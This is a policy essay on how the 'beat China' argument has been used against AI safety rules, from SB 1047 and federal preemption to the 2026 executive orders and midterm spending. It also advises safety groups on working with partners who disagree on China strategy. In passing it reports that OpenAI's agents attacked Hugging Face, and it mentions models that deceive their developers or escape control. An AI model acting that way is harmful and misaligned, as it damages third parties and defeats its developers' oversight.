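California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. The China argument may have added to a general worry about driving AI companies away, but there is little reason to think it was decisive.

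**OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan (March 2025).** Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. It also asked for relief from state AI laws, arguing that Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey them. The submission shows how a company can use one argument to support many requests, most of them unrelated to safety.

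**The Action Plan (July 2025)** called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules, much as OpenAI had asked. OpenAI may not have persuaded anyone, since several of the president's AI advisers came from investment firms and companies that wanted the same things. The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and support research into understanding and controlling AI systems. So safety was still in the plan, mostly as research and testing, with few obligations for companies.

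In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that the US would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI then challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.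 Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but the original law was mainly about discrimination, and Colorado's governor had doubts about it from the start.

The best evidence for the charge is an executive order that Trump nearly signed in May 2026. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for 14 to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical systems (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026)). The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on their way, according to Lawfare.

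Trump said he disliked certain aspects of the order and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* carries a report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay. Sacks had reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice (Fortune, 2026). Trump was about to adopt a safety measure, but changed his mind after hearing objections and gave China as a reason. We still can't separate the China argument from the commercial interests of the people making it.

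The White House released a version of the order 12 days later. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days for review. If the objections caused the change, they delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the longest review period by up to two-thirds. That is a real loss for safety, but the government still ended up with more testing than it had in April.

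### Safety rules that survived it

State legislatures have been fairly resistant to the argument. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

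Some state Republicans also want rules. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, plans to bring back a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and protect employees who report problems. He told a panel in December that a proposed three-year federal override of state laws was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

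He was talking about the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes.

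The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker counter-evidence. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it about two weeks after he rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company could cite it as a reason for Congress not to pass a law. Still, it shows that the president accepted some precautions despite his belief in a race.

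Precautions seem to do best with this government when they look like defence measures. The draft order on testing followed official alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order would have had the National Security Agency evaluate frontier models in secret, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former official told CyberScoop that the administration had come in promising no guardrails, and had no better word than "guardrails" for what it now wanted to do.

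Officials who think of AI safety as defence will naturally look for models that help with hacking and weapons, and may pay less attention to a model that deceives its developers. The public and Chinese officials also learn very little from classified tests. A group that presents safety as defence to get testing started should therefore ask the government to include loss of control in the tests and to publish at least a summary.

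### Whether giving up rules buys security

The discussion so far has covered whether the argument works politically. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines whether it is true. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, then tests three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice.

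The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But estimates of the gap measured in months have been steadier. Any one advantage disappears quickly, as Abiri says, but a country that keeps moving faster can keep replacing it. His argument is strong against relying on a single sprint, but weaker if one country is permanently faster.

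The second assumption is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri thinks the opposite is often true, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and he says environmental standards created Tesla and BYD. That comparison is doubtful, because emissions rules gave people a reason to make and buy electric cars, while a testing requirement gives nobody much reason to buy a frontier model. A review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which supports a more modest claim that good rules do companies little harm.

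China itself offers some evidence for that claim. More than 700 generative AI models had completed the government's filing process by the end of 2025, Lawfare reports, and the industry still moved quickly. But the filing process largely concerns censorship, and Chinese companies are still behind American ones, so this doesn't prove that review has no effect on speed.

The third assumption Abiri disputes is that speed without safeguards makes a country safer overall. He worries about cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, small groups making biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody can control in the long term. In all three periods, the danger can come from an American model. About a year after he wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supports his argument.

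Abiri is less convincing when he says that deregulation hands adversaries the same capabilities. American rules wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model. Rules that made American companies protect their models from theft would help, and they would protect the American lead as well as the public. Abiri makes a good case against getting rid of rules wholesale, but he doesn't show that every rule does more good than harm. Few opponents of a particular bill accept the premise of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that any extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk.

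### When a rule really does cost speed

Some rules slow companies down, and speed can matter for security. If a hostile state is about to get a model that finds software flaws automatically, defenders need an equally good model first. A rule that delayed that model by three months could leave hospitals and power companies exposed to attack. Supporters of regulation sometimes write as if this trade-off didn't exist, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss them.

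How much a rule reduces the US lead depends on what it delays. The whole lead may be only 17 weeks, but a 90-day wait before release would use up much less of it than a 90-day pause in training. The draft order would also have let security testers in industries such as finance and healthcare see models early, reducing the danger to defenders.

Delaying a release does more harm if winning means having the world use American AI. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, takes this view and argues that the contest will depend largely on who innovates and spreads AI fastest. By that measure, the US loses ground in any month when customers in other countries can choose only a Chinese model. This worry about trade and influence is reasonable, but it has little to do with who first builds a system that could dominate everyone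 else.

China barely figures in the industry's own estimate of what state AI rules cost. CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. These figures depend on the trade group's assumptions. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also worries that conflicting state laws will burden small businesses. That is a fair objection to many state laws, but very few small businesses train models above the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

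### What the 2026 midterms can tell us

Two political networks funded largely by people in the AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. These are the figures in Bloomberg's report, which NDTV Profit republished:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
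| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| New York primary | $15 million for Alex Bores | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive general election race supported Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts AI groups' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats. That is well below the sum of the networks' own figures, so the totals are uncertain.

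Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future can't easily claim the result as a victory over regulation. The fight seems to have hurt the network as well, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

The money didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation. The group may still benefit from its spending, because blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one.

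Anyone who says that a leadership-first position always displaces safety rules has to explain Anthropic's support for Public First.

The exit polls are harder to interpret. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

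These results can both be right, because many people will say data centres mattered when asked about them directly but will name prices or the economy when asked what mattered most. Buchanan also found that voters put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65% opposed having one built in their community. As reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). Someone who wants the US to beat China could easily vote against a data centre nearby, so neither the survey nor the election results show what voters think about the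 race. The Democratic landslide also makes it harder to say how much AI contributed to any one result.

Two surveys from 2025 come closer. A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the US compete, asked Americans to choose between safety and speed. It found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop it as fast as possible. A survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe, or never built. The answers agree even though the sponsors lean in opposite directions.

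But neither question specified what China would be doing in the meantime, which the China argument depends on. It would be worth running a survey that tells a random half of respondents that China would carry on regardless, and the other half that China had accepted the same limits and inspections. The difference in support would show how much the argument affects people's views, and the second group's answers would show how many want an agreement. A leadership-first group and a coordination-first group could pay for the survey together.

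### A test for a policy text

To check whether China is displacing safety in a bill, brief or speech, a reader can delete every reference to China and see what is left. On the website against SB 1047, the remaining argument is that testing would slow companies down, and the writer would have to say by how much and why that is worse than releasing an untested model. OpenAI's request on copyright becomes a company's request for cheaper training data, which may be reasonable but isn't about safety. Broadband Breakfast reported that when Trump postponed the order in May, he also worried that oversight could become a "blocker" while AI was bringing in investment and jobs. That is an economic argument, and he would still have to say why those gains are worth the risk.

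The order itself passes, because finding flaws in banks' and hospitals' software before a powerful model becomes public is worthwhile even if China has no AI industry. The proposed audits of recursive self-improvement also pass, because a model that escapes its developers' control is dangerous regardless of who is second in AI.

A text that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong, because China might really be the reason a rule is too burdensome. The next step is to put China back into the argument and ask for an estimate. Opponents who say a rule would help China catch up should be able to say roughly how many weeks of delay it would cause, and whether it would delay training or only release. The test doesn't work for export controls, which have no purpose once you delete the country they restrict.

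Safety groups should apply the same check to their own work. A brief that justifies government testing only as a way for America to beat China may persuade policymakers in Washington this year, but it gives them no reason to keep the tests if relations improve or Chinese companies fall far behind.

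## Deciding whether to work with a group that disagrees on strategy

When a safety group wants to pass a testing law or study Chinese AI, the obvious partner may disagree with it about China. EffectiveAdvocate had started to discount groups on the other side. That is a poor rule, because you can infer little from a group's strategy about whether its evidence is honest or whether it keeps its promises. It is better to decide project by project. A group can find out what the disagreement is about, compare the downsides of cooperating and refusing, ask the other group a few questions, and then estimate what the project would do. Groups on either side can use these steps.

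### What the disagreement is about

Two groups might recommend different policies on China for several reasons:

- They disagree about facts, such as how long the US lead is or what China's government would sign.
- They have different values. One might think a world run by China would be nearly as bad as extinction, and the other might think it much less bad.
- They disagree about political tactics, such as whether a bill needs a paragraph on China to win Republican votes.
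- One of them has an interest in the answer, because its income or standing depends on it.

Only a group's interests are in themselves a reason to discount what it says, and only on subjects those interests affect. A disagreement about facts is a reason to compare evidence. A difference in values doesn't make either group's research less accurate, but it helps predict when the groups will stop working together. A group that would accept a 40% risk of losing control of AI to stop China from winning won't support the same treaty as one that would accept only 15%.

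Tactics are a harder case. If a group exaggerates its views on China to get meetings, nobody can trust its public statements to reflect what it believes. Some people in the field suspect policy staff in Washington of doing this, because a soft line on China is politically damaging there, but their evidence is little more than impressions. It is worth asking such a group in private what it thinks.

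Two groups can use the arithmetic about racing to tell these reasons apart. Before seeing the other's answers, each group writes down four numbers: the chance of losing control if the US races, the chance if it doesn't, the chance that restraint leads to an agreement, and how good a controlled Chinese future would be compared with an American one. They disagree about facts if they differ mainly on the first three numbers, and about values if they differ on the last. If their numbers are nearly the same but they still want different policies, the reason is probably tactics or interests.

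People tend to assume, without checking, that they disagree with the other side more than they do. Thompson and Hastie, in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports two studies, one on abortion and one on politics more generally, in which partisans exaggerated how far their adversaries disagreed with them. They perceived the most disagreement on the values that mattered most to their own side. If that applies here, coordination-first groups will underestimate how much leadership-first groups worry about losing control of AI, and leadership-first groups will underestimate how much coordination-first groups mind Chinese dominance.

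### What working together can cost

The most obvious drawback is that you may lend credibility to a message you think is harmful. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the US and China as competing for advanced chips, and said China had tried to keep its access by smuggling chips, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher objected by email that companies were doing most of the competing, and that Google and Microsoft cared more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's. The researcher added that the smugglers, buyers and investors were many different people, and that calling them all "China" encouraged readers to think in terms of us and them.

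The researcher later published the email. One reader agreed with its general point but replied that governments did matter, citing export controls, subsidies and the Taiwanese government's help in founding the chipmaker TSMC.

The researcher wrote because the newsletter was careful and had many readers. A group with the same qualities gives weight to such wording when it co-signs it. The exchange is evidence that people worry about this effect, but not that a few sentences in a newsletter made anyone more hostile to China. It is also a good example of how to object without falling out, because the researcher wrote privately first, quoted the exact sentences, praised the rest of the newsletter, and later admitted to having been unkind in places.

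Working with one group can also alienate other allies. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how people worried about extreme risks from AI formed unusually close ties with AI companies but largely failed to form coalitions with AI ethics researchers, who work on problems such as bias and privacy. Campos and Schiff think the ethics researchers were the more natural allies. The two sides first disagreed about which problems mattered most, and later events made the quarrel worse. For example, some ethics researchers resented the attention Geoffrey Hinton got for leaving Google in 2023 over AI risk, because he hadn't reacted the same way when Google pushed out their colleague Timnit Gebru. Ties to the companies probably added to the distrust, so a coordination-first group that signs a letter with Anthropic should expect some of its other allies to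 object.

Outsiders may also see groups that cooperate as a single bloc, as Politico did in October 2023. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was using a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He linked the fellows to RAND, CSET, the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics told him that this network was drawing attention away from present harms and towards licensing rules that would protect the biggest companies.

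The article contains evidence that people in the network disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of RAND had recommended it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies and that its fellows held varied views on existential risk. These details did not spread widely. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website.

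The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* grouped "national security hawks and effective altruists" together as supporters of export controls. A coordination-first group that opposes the controls could easily get the same label because it shares a funder with their supporters.

That funder pays for a great deal. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff. Bordelon lists some of the larger grants to organisations in this debate:

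| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
| --- | --- |
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity, spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, late 2022 |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million, 2022 |

CSET and RAND have said that donors don't influence their conclusions, and CSET's mixed record on China suggests that its main donor doesn't dictate its positions. But if two groups with the same funder endorse the same letter, a sceptical official may count them as one endorsement. Both groups could also lose their funding at once. Campos and Schiff cite Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, ending a large source of AI safety funding.

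A dominant donor's preferences can also shape which groups exist. Around the end of 2024, an Open Philanthropy staff member acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of its money, didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The staff member said other donors had millions available for that work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Critics doubted this claim and thought the foundation's preferences had discouraged people from making proposals.

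A group that shares a plan with a rival should assume it may end up in a newspaper. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups started by eBay's founder. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Six months later, Politico reported on the email, including his request for secrecy. RAND explained that the draft wasn't final. This is only a rough parallel, because the recipients weren't on the other side of a dispute about China.

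### Why cooperation can look like a grab for power

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) helps explain the Politico story. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire people who share its concerns. He argued, without accusing anyone of selfishness, that outsiders can't easily distinguish a group that wants power for good reasons from one that just wants power, so they resist both.

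He listed some forms this resistance had taken, including conspiratorial journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy and a movement for open-source AI. He expected the fights to get harder as more people realised that control of AI was worth having, because some of the newcomers would be very good at winning them. He advised doing more work that the public would see as legitimate, and caring less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He also warned against thinking it is your job to "ensure" that everything goes well, because people who think that way try to control others, provoke a backlash, and then want more control.

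A leadership-first group that believes it must keep China behind and a coordination-first group that believes it must get a treaty can each come to see the other as an obstacle to remove. If they coordinate in private, they will look more like the network in Politico's article. They can reduce that risk by publishing what they agree on, what they disagree on and who paid for the work. For example, outsiders would be less likely to suspect a plot behind a letter if its signatories openly disagreed about export controls.

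A later reviewer of Ngo's essay rated it nearly useless, because once voters cared about AI safety, it would become a partisan issue whatever the community did. On this view, getting enough public attention to pass laws means accepting some polarisation. The reviewer may be right, but publishing a funder's name takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even if it only delays polarisation.

### What refusing can cost

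A group that refuses to work with another can lose access to policymakers. Bordelon reported that in 2023 the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and that at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI. A group that refused to deal with anyone connected to Open Philanthropy, as Horizon is, would have given up an easy way to reach those offices. A leadership-first group that avoids coordination advocates may also miss out on what they have learned from talking to Chinese scientists.

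Duplicated work is harder to document, since nobody records which studies repeat a colleague's work. But the field is small. Campos and Schiff note that no more than a few dozen people work on some promising research topics, and that demand for the field's few policy experts surged after ChatGPT. If both camps want to know how many smuggled chips are in China, it makes little sense for each to have its own researcher search the same customs records.

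Public quarrels between safety groups can help their opponents. If one group calls another warmongers, and the second calls the first dupes of Beijing, a company fighting a testing law can quote both and say that even safety groups don't trust each other. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that people in the field feel they get "one shot" before Congress stops paying attention. He was worried that long-term risks would crowd out present harms, but safety groups could also waste that chance by fighting over China.

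### How much to trust your suspicions

Each side probably thinks worse of the other than it should. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) argued that people in a political conflict see their opponents as stronger and more "evil" than they really are. It tested parts of this argument with a survey of 200 people involved in land use and water policy around Lake Tahoe, where conflict had been intense since the mid-1960s. Respondents wrongly questioned their opponents' motives and underestimated how reasonably those opponents behaved. The results on power were mixed, according to the research review in *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015).

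The theory explains the two errors separately. People remember defeats more vividly than victories, so they overestimate how often their opponents win. They also find it hard to think well of both themselves and their opponents, so they exaggerate how much their opponents' beliefs differ from their own.

Fischer and colleagues looked for the same errors in Switzerland, where politics is unusually consensual, using 212 interviews with people involved in nine major policy decisions between 2001 and 2006. They too found more evidence that people exaggerate disagreement than that they exaggerate opponents' power. Interest groups and parties suffered more from the devil shift than government bodies did, and powerful organisations more than weak ones. In AI policy, this would mean people are more likely to misjudge Anthropic or Coefficient Giving than a small research institute.

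Meeting regularly doesn't reliably reduce the devil shift. At Lake Tahoe, fewer people showed it in later surveys, partly because the parties had negotiated a new management plan in 1987 and policymaking had become more cooperative. But *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) found no such improvement among people who sat together on official committees about wolves, bears and other large carnivores. The study used surveys from 2013 to 2017 to compare each coalition's rating of its own power with its opponents' rating of it, so it is weak evidence on whether the committees made people less suspicious of each other's motives.

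Nobody has measured the devil shift between AI safety groups. It may be weaker than at Lake Tahoe, because the groups share an aim and many of their staff know each other. But Nilsson and colleagues found that the shift was stronger between coalitions defined by shared beliefs than between those defined by shared identity, and the two camps in AI safety differ mainly in their beliefs.

There is also some evidence that people judge their opponents less harshly than the theory suggests. *We tend to see our political opponents as stupid rather than evil* (Reynolds, 2022) describes research in which Americans were more likely to see their opponents as unintelligent than as immoral. That fits this dispute fairly well, since supporters of US leadership tend to call supporters of international coordination naive about China, and are called naive about controlling AI in return.

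A particular suspicion may still be right, because some groups would give up safety to get ahead. But before a group concludes that about a possible partner, it should have evidence such as a document, a vote or a broken promise, not just a bad feeling about the partner's talk of winning.

### Whether a radical wing helps or hurts

Some groups avoid working with more radical ones because they fear guilt by association. Research on radical flank effects, meaning the effects of a movement's radicals on its moderates, gives them some reason to worry less. A 1984 study by the sociologist Herbert Haines examined the income of major American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate organisations received much more money from outside donors as Black activism became more radical, and Haines concluded that the radicals had contributed to the increase. Much else changed during those years,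 so his data can't show exactly how much the radicals contributed.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 participants in total, who read about factions of the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate faction more when another faction in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, even though their description was the same. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

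Campos and Schiff caution that researchers have found both helpful and harmful effects and still disagree about them. The two thought AI safety had missed the helpful effects because it lacked a strong protest movement. They also describe Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who played both parts himself. He threatened companies such as Revlon with hostile adverts and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees, and he got the companies to change.

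These findings apply only partly to the argument over China. The treaty groups make radical demands but mostly use ordinary tactics such as lobbying and peaceful protest, and the experiments give little reason to expect those demands alone to make other groups look moderate. The two strategies also call for different things, rather than stronger and weaker versions of the same thing. A campaign for a worldwide halt might make a testing law look modest, which would please both sides, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same for export controls.

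The harm could also be greater in AI safety than in the experiments, which described the factions as clearly separate. Journalists have already treated RAND and the Center for AI Safety as parts of one network. If a protester attacked a data centre, many officials might blame the whole field. A moderate group can protect itself by being open about its disagreements with more radical groups, and it can do this without denouncing them and while still working with them on a particular bill.

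### Questions for a possible partner

Four questions help to separate a partner from a rival. A group should be prepared to answer them itself before asking anyone else.

| Question | Reassuring answer from a leadership-first group | Reassuring answer from a coordination-first group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would you back a verified mutual slowdown? | Yes, even if the US lead stopped growing | Yes, and we would oppose one that nobody could verify |
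| What would change your mind? | China accepting inspections of its largest data centres | China rejecting a specific public offer of equal limits |
| Do you correct false claims that help your side? | We have said publicly that a claim about Chinese progress was exaggerated | We have said publicly that a claim about Chinese restraint was exaggerated |
| Who pays you? | A published list of donors, and advice that would cost one of them money | The same |

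The question about a slowdown is the most useful one to ask a leadership-first group because it distinguishes people who want a lead for safety from those who want it for other reasons. Some will say no because they think verification is impossible, so the next question is whether they would agree to a slowdown if inspections worked. Someone who still says no has a different aim, and the two groups should cooperate only on projects that serve both aims.

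A group that can't say what would change its mind may be honest, but there is little point in funding joint research with it. A group's record of correcting false claims deserves more weight than the answers it gives, because the record is harder to fake. CSET has a good record here, since it corrected exaggerated fears about Chinese AI while also making the case for chip controls.

A group's financial ties are easy to find but hard to interpret. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had money in Anthropic, one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz said any returns would go back into philanthropy. Bordelon's article quotes the foundation arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost companies like Anthropic more than anyone else. Moskovitz's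 critics argued that licensing would protect those companies from smaller competitors.

When people can't agree on how a donor's money would bias a recommendation, knowing who the donor is won't settle whether the recommendation is sincere. Advice that plainly hurt the donor is better evidence. Disclosure still matters, and it has to be complete. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, but Bordelon found a 2022 document saying the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the contradiction is smaller than it sounds, but it still made Horizon look evasive.

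A serious concern about a group rarely rules out every joint project. If a group repeats claims it knows are false, other groups shouldn't publish research with it, but they might still support the same amendment. If a group is honest but wants American dominance for its own sake, its data may be reliable, but a group that puts international coordination first shouldn't show it a draft negotiating plan.

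### A joint letter, with numbers

Suppose a leadership-first group writes a letter supporting a law requiring safety testing, and asks a coordination-first group to sign it. The second group thinks its signature would raise the law's chance of passing from 10% to 16%. But the letter says America needs the law to beat China, and the second group thinks endorsing this wording would lower the chance of a later agreement with China from 20% to 19%. These numbers are invented.

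Signing adds 6 percentage points to the chance of the law and takes 1 point off the chance of the agreement:

gain from signing = 0.06 × value of the law − 0.01 × value of the agreement

So the group should sign unless it thinks the agreement is worth more than six times as much as the law. If the wording would instead lower the chance of an agreement by 3 points, to 17%, the limit falls to two times. The table sets the value of the law at 1.

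| Value of the agreement | Gain if its chance falls by 1 point | Gain if its chance falls by 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| 10 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

A group that values the agreement ten times as much as the law should refuse in both cases, and refusing doesn't have to mean it distrusts the people who wrote the letter. If a group values the agreement only four times as much, its answer depends on whether the damage is 1 point or 3, and nobody can estimate a letter's effect that precisely.

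That group should try to change the wording. Suppose that without the sentence about China, the letter would raise the law's chance by only 4 points, to 14%, but would not hurt the prospects for an agreement. Signing would be worth 0.04 however much the group values the agreement. If the original wording would lower the agreement's chance by 1 point, anyone who values the agreement at more than twice the law should prefer the new version. The leadership-first group may prefer its original sentence, but it is still better off getting the signature, which would raise the law's chance from 10% to 14%.

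The law might also make an agreement easier to reach, for instance by giving the US tested methods it could offer to share with China. If passing the law raised the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points, then making the law 6 points more likely to pass would make an agreement 0.6 points more likely. The original letter would then reduce the chance of an agreement by 0.4 points instead of 1, and signing it would be worthwhile unless the agreement were worth more than 15 times as much as the law. A coordination-first group that ignores this effect will refuse too many letters.

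The same reasoning applies when the roles are reversed. If a coordination-first group wrote a letter supporting the same law and called chip controls warmongering in it, a leadership-first group would weigh the law's better chance of passing against the damage to the controls. It would have just as good a reason to ask for different wording.

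## Choosing institutions to manage the disagreement

Two groups can settle the wording of one letter by email, but they will disagree again over the next bill. If they expect to keep working together, they need a regular way to test each other's claims, say what they agree on and criticise each other. The best institution for this depends on what they are arguing about. A study can help with a factual dispute about China, but it can't settle how bad a Chinese victory would be.

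| Arrangement | What it can settle | What it costs | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial collaboration | A factual question on which both sides accept the same test | Months of work, perhaps 30 to 80 hours a person | One side rejects the test after seeing the result |
| Joint statement | Whether people support a particular sentence | Weeks of drafting | Signatories oppose every policy that would carry it out |
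| Expert report | What the evidence shows and where experts disagree | About a year and a large team | Governments stop backing or using it |
| Track II dialogue | What experts in rival countries could both accept | Years of contact and some political risk | Officials never take up its ideas |
| Rules among organisations | How groups criticise each other and share work | A few hours a month | Members stop telling each other their plans |

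### What adversarial collaboration can do

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something close to this on AI risk. It began with a tournament in 2022 between specialists and superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had moved the other much.

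The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

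Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 cruxes, and made quick forecasts on 33 and detailed ones on four.

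The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response to AI that spring as their reason.

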